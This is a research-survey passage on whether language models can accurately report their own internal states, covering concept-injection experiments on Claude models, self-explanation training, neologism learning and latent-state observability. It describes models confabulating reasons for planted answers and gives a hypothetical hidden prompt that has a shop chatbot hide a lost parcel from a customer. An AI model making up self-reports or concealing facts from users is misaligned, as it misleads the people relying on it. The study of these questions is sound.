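Nobody can tell whether a model's report of its state is accurate without knowing that state, so Lindsey put a known state into the model. Lindsey first made a vector for each of 50 randomly chosen words. For "dust", this meant recording the model's activations just before it responded to "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, asked whether it detected one, and added the vector while it answered.

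The best results came from injecting a concept at a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude Opus 4.1, where the model succeeded in about 20% of trials. To succeed, it had to report an injected thought before mentioning the word, identify the concept and stay coherent. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the responses. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models that Lindsey tested claimed to detect one.

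Lindsey tested whether the vectors had just made the model more likely to answer "yes" by adding them while it answered unrelated questions to which it normally says "no". It did not say "yes" more often. The vector for dust might also have made the model more likely to mention dust, and claiming to detect an insertion might have been the easiest way to do so. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt to let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing. The model still detected the insertion in 18% of 50 trials.

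In some failed trials, the injected concept still appeared in the model's answer. With the vector for "ocean", the model wrote that it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm. With the vector for "amphitheaters" in a later layer, it began to write that nothing had been inserted, produced the word mid-sentence, and only then reported that something was odd. A reader could have spotted the stray word just as easily, so Lindsey did not count cases like this as successes.

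The model could also detect an insertion without being able to identify it. When Lindsey added random vectors at a much greater strength, Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought in 9 of 100 trials. It named things with no visible pattern, such as a mirror, water and Pennsylvania. It may have been right that something was there but invented the content. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up study, grades detection and identification separately. Its prompt states that half the trials contain an insertion, so a model that always said "yes" would answer correctly in half of them, but it would still have to name the word to be graded correct on identification.

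Lindsey's main result is good evidence that Opus 4.1 can sometimes report correctly on a state that causes the report. Whether the model has privileged access depends on which outsider it is compared with. Someone who sees only the conversation can't know about the dust until the model mentions it, but an observer with access to the activations could compare them with the 50 stored vectors and would probably do much better than 20%.

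The case for meaning is weaker. Lindsey treats the vector as standing for dust because it came from a prompt containing the word "dust", and acknowledges that such vectors may have other meanings for the model. The experiment shows a consistent route from the word "dust" to a vector and back to the same word, but Harnad's Chinese dictionary also contains routes like that.

### Making a model misremember its intentions

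In another of Lindsey's experiments, the model uses an earlier state without anyone asking it to describe one. The model reads a sentence and must give the first word that comes to mind, but the researcher supplies the answer, such as "bread". In the next turn, the researcher asks whether the model meant to say that. Models typically answer, correctly, that it was an accident.

Lindsey then added the vector for "bread" to the model's activations on the original sentence, before the supplied answer. Opus 4.1 accepted "bread" as its own choice more often, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Adding the vector for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, and neither did adding the "bread" vector only after the answer. The model therefore seems to check the answer against what it had been about to say.

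This report depends on an internal state, but it is false because the researcher chose the word. The experiment shows how a model could use evidence about itself that isn't in the text, and that anyone who can tamper with that evidence can mislead the model. The effect was strongest in a layer just over halfway through the model, different from the one that worked best for detecting inserted concepts. Lindsey takes this difference as a sign that models have several narrow mechanisms rather than one general ability to inspect themselves.

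### Echoes of human testimony

Opus 4.1's reports of detecting dust or poetry often included further details, such as descriptions of a gentle intrusion or a concept that felt artificially prominent. Lindsey could verify only the detection and identification of the concept, and warns that the other details may be embellishment.

*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (Khadangi, 2026) describes where such language could come from. People write about their experiences, models learn to continue that writing, and readers understand the output through their own experiences. Khadangi is arguing about consciousness, but the worry also applies to a model's claims about what its states represent. Haiku's account of carrying the one looks like a clear case, since many school textbooks describe that method.

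Human writing can explain why a model describes an unusual state as an intrusion, but not why it names dust when the researcher inserted dust and poetry when the researcher inserted poetry. Choosing the inserted concept at random therefore partly addresses the worry that the model's reports come from human writing. This evidence is much weaker when the question is vague. Lindsey also asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injected thoughts. The answer was yes 20% of the time with no insertion and 42% of the time with one, but only 2 of the 50 answers with an insertion suggested that the model had detected the concept.

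### Knowing oneself and knowing a near relation

To show that it has privileged access to its own states, a model has to judge them more accurately than someone else with comparable evidence. Lindsey reports that Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, and that these models did better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. Binder and colleagues concluded that the models were drawing on access to themselves that others lack.

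Song and colleagues, who tested what models report about their own knowledge of language, were more sceptical. They found that models are better at predicting other models that resemble them, and that being the same model gives no advantage beyond this resemblance. Identical twins may likewise guess each other's answers to a questionnaire better than a stranger could, without access to each other's minds. A fair test of privileged access should therefore compare how well a model predicts itself with how well a closely similar model predicts it.

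In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested how well models could describe internal states of Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available language model. They used features, which are recurring patterns in the model's activations that another program had already separated out and labelled. For example, a feature that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" could have the label "city names". They trained several models to produce a feature's label from its vector alone, then tested them on features left out of the training.

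A judge model scored how well each description matched the existing label. In a harder test, the models described complete activations instead of single features. Another language model read each description and predicted where in a text the activation pattern would be strong, and the score measured how closely its predictions followed the real pattern. A perfect score on either test is 100.

| Source of the description | Match with the label | Prediction from the description |
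|---|---|---|
| the target, after training | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, from a different family | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| the target, without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The target described itself much better than Qwen did, and Li and colleagues take this as support for privileged access, the idea that a model has special access to itself. But the earlier Llama model described the target just as well, despite being a different model. Li and colleagues suggest that performance depends on how similar the two models' activations are. The larger Llama's results support this, because its second score was only 12.6 until the researchers trained a translation that lined up its activations with the target's. These results fit Song and colleagues'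 explanation at least as well as they fit privileged access.

The trained model isn't strictly describing itself either. Training changes the explainer and leaves the target as it was, so the two are closely related but not identical. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and say they use "self-explaining" in a looser sense.

A close relationship between the explaining model and the model it explains still helps when training data is scarce. With only 0.8% of the training features, the target reached 71% of its final score for matching the labels, while Qwen reached 35% of its own lower final score. The target's descriptions also predicted the features' activity slightly better than the labels it had learned from (45.1 against 43.3), so a model can sometimes improve on its training labels instead of only repeating them. But the program that checks the predictions still has to interpret descriptions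 such as "city names" as English.

### Predicting what a hint will do

Another of Li and colleagues' tasks needs no labels for internal states. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions that ended with a hint such as "Hint: A". The hint changed Qwen's answer in about half the examples. They trained models to predict whether Qwen's answer would change without the hint, and what the new answer would be.

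After this training, Qwen got both parts right 83.4% of the time, compared with 58.1% for a Llama model trained to predict Qwen. Without the training, Qwen got both right 8.9% of the time and rarely predicted that removing a hint would matter. In a similar test, the researchers altered activations inside Qwen while it completed sentences such as "Paris is the capital of". Qwen predicted the outcome correctly 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama and 5.0% for untrained Qwen.

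Someone who thought the letters A to D were meaningless could check the predictions about hints by comparing each predicted letter with the letter Qwen gives when the hint is removed. The predictions are correct reports about what causes Qwen's answers, but they don't describe what any state represents. Llama comes from a different model family, so the case for privileged access would be stronger if Qwen also outperformed a closely related model.

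### A model defines a word it has just learned

Researchers can also give a model a new word and ask what it means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a token to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, and adjusted only that token's vector. In one experiment, they gave Gemma no definition of the token, only training examples that asked for a "~ answer", with the token in place of "~", and had responses each about one sentence long.

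When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the new token, one of its suggestions was "lack". This seems wrong to an English speaker, but the researchers tried it by asking Gemma for a "lack answer". The average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The training examples averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed

(42.9 − 15.8) / (42.9 − 1.2) = 65%

of the gap between Gemma's usual behaviour and the examples. It also worked on Gemini-2.5-Flash, a different Google model, where the median response fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

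In plug-in evaluation, researchers replace the new word with the model's own definition and measure whether the behaviour stays the same. They tried this with seven kinds of answer, using both single synonyms and longer definitions. The table gives the share of the gap that each closed.

| Training examples | New word | Long definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| one-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
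| flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long definitions were partly the work of Gemini-2.5-Flash, which turned Gemma's answers to twelve questions about each word into a single instruction. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that for "like", Gemini relied on how often Gemma used the word in its answers, not on what Gemma said about it. The definition for wrong answers went too far, asking for things like random words and strings of characters, and it produced worse answers than the training examples had.

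Gemma used the "like" token exactly as it was trained to, but its synonyms for the token were wrong in another way. It gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The researchers had started the token's vector from the vector for "single", which they chose because it was unrelated to the concept. The synonyms seem to describe that starting point rather than what training made the vector do.

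Of these experiments, plug-in evaluation comes closest to testing a meaning that a model gives one of its own tokens. A person can count sentences without any view about what "lack" means. But the test establishes only that two expressions have similar effects, and the researchers fixed the effect by choosing the examples. It doesn't test for privileged access, since an outsider who read a few of the training responses could also have suggested "answer in one sentence".

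### States that are ready to become words

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which looks for internal states that a model is in a position to put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, does not ask the model anything. It measures how a small change to the activations in one layer would affect what the model writes, now or later:

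J<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[∂h<sub>final,t′</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ,t</sub>]

Here h<sub>ℓ,t</sub> is the activations in layer ℓ at position t in the text, and h<sub>final,t′</sub> is the activations in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The fraction measures how much the second changes when the first changes slightly. E is the average over positions and 1,000 prompts. The researchers multiply an activation by J<sub>ℓ</sub> and apply the model's usual final step, which gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce.

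When asked to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simply counted to five. As it counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the output.

These labels depend less on the researchers than a probe's labels do. The words come from the model's own vocabulary and its tendency to use them, so nobody had to sort sentences into "halfway" and "not halfway". The researchers still chose which prompts to average over, and they read "halfway" as English.

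A state's tendency to produce a word doesn't show that it has the word's meaning, so it matters what else the state does. Anthropic says that once the state for "France" is active, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Suppose a researcher replaces the state for France with the one for Japan. If the answers become Tokyo, the yen and Asia, one state is contributing to several conclusions, as an inferentialist would expect of a state that meant France. Someone who shares Searle's view would reply that the answers are only three more words that people can interpret.

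When Anthropic blocked these states, Claude still spoke fluently, used correct grammar and recalled simple facts, but it lost its more complex reasoning abilities. Most of what a model does therefore seems to happen outside the states it can readily put into words. This might explain Haiku's mistake about carrying. If the calculation ran in a part of the model that cannot feed into a report, its explanation would have had to come from somewhere else.

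Gurnee and colleagues also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and removing the states the training had implanted largely undid the improvement. This is good evidence that the model acts on some of the same states it would use in a report. But it also means developers can change the model's reports and behaviour together, so agreement between the two doesn't show that the model discovered anything about itself.

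The lens misses concepts that take more than one token to express, and its results for roughly the first third of the model's layers are mostly unreadable. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which supports the method more than the larger claims about reasoning. A researcher can use the lens to read the model's states without asking the model, so the lens is not evidence that the model has privileged access to them.

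### Recovering a model's state from its tokens

Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* that an outsider can identify every state of an ordinary language model, as long as all its text is visible. The model's activations depend only on its parameters and the tokens in its context window, the stretch of text it can use at one time. Anyone with a copy of the model and those tokens can therefore reproduce the activations.

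This eventually holds even if the beginning of the text is missing. Suppose a model's window holds four tokens and starts with four that the observer can't see. After the model writes one token, the window contains three hidden tokens and one visible one. After it writes four, the hidden tokens have all dropped out, and the observer knows the whole window. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, proves the result for a window of any length.

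They also define what it is for two texts to have the same meaning for a model. If φ is the function that takes a text to the model's resulting state, the meaning of a text x is the set

M(x) = {x′ : φ(x′) = φ(x)},

which contains every text that puts the model in the same state as x. On this definition, an observer who can recover the state can also recover the meaning. But the definition only says when two texts mean the same, not what they are about.

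The result makes it unlikely that a model's states have a private meaning of the kind Wittgenstein's diarist wanted. If a model reports that a state has a meaning only it could recognise, an engineer can reproduce the state in a copy and ask the copy, which will give the same answers with the same probabilities. The model's only possible advantage in describing itself is therefore convenience or less computation. Song and colleagues treat it this way when they compare methods by how much computation they need. Inserted concepts are an exception because the text does not determine them, so an observer also has to know about the insertion.

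Hidden instructions are a more common exception. Companies often give a model a system prompt, a set of instructions that users don't see, and real context windows are long enough to hold it throughout a conversation. Liu and colleagues show that different internal states can then produce the same visible text. Suppose a shop uses the hidden prompt to tell its chatbot either that a customer's parcel has arrived at the depot, or that the parcel is lost but the chatbot must not worry the customer. In both cases, the chatbot writes, "Your order is being processed." The customer can't tell from this sentence which state the model is in, but the shop can, because it has the prompt.
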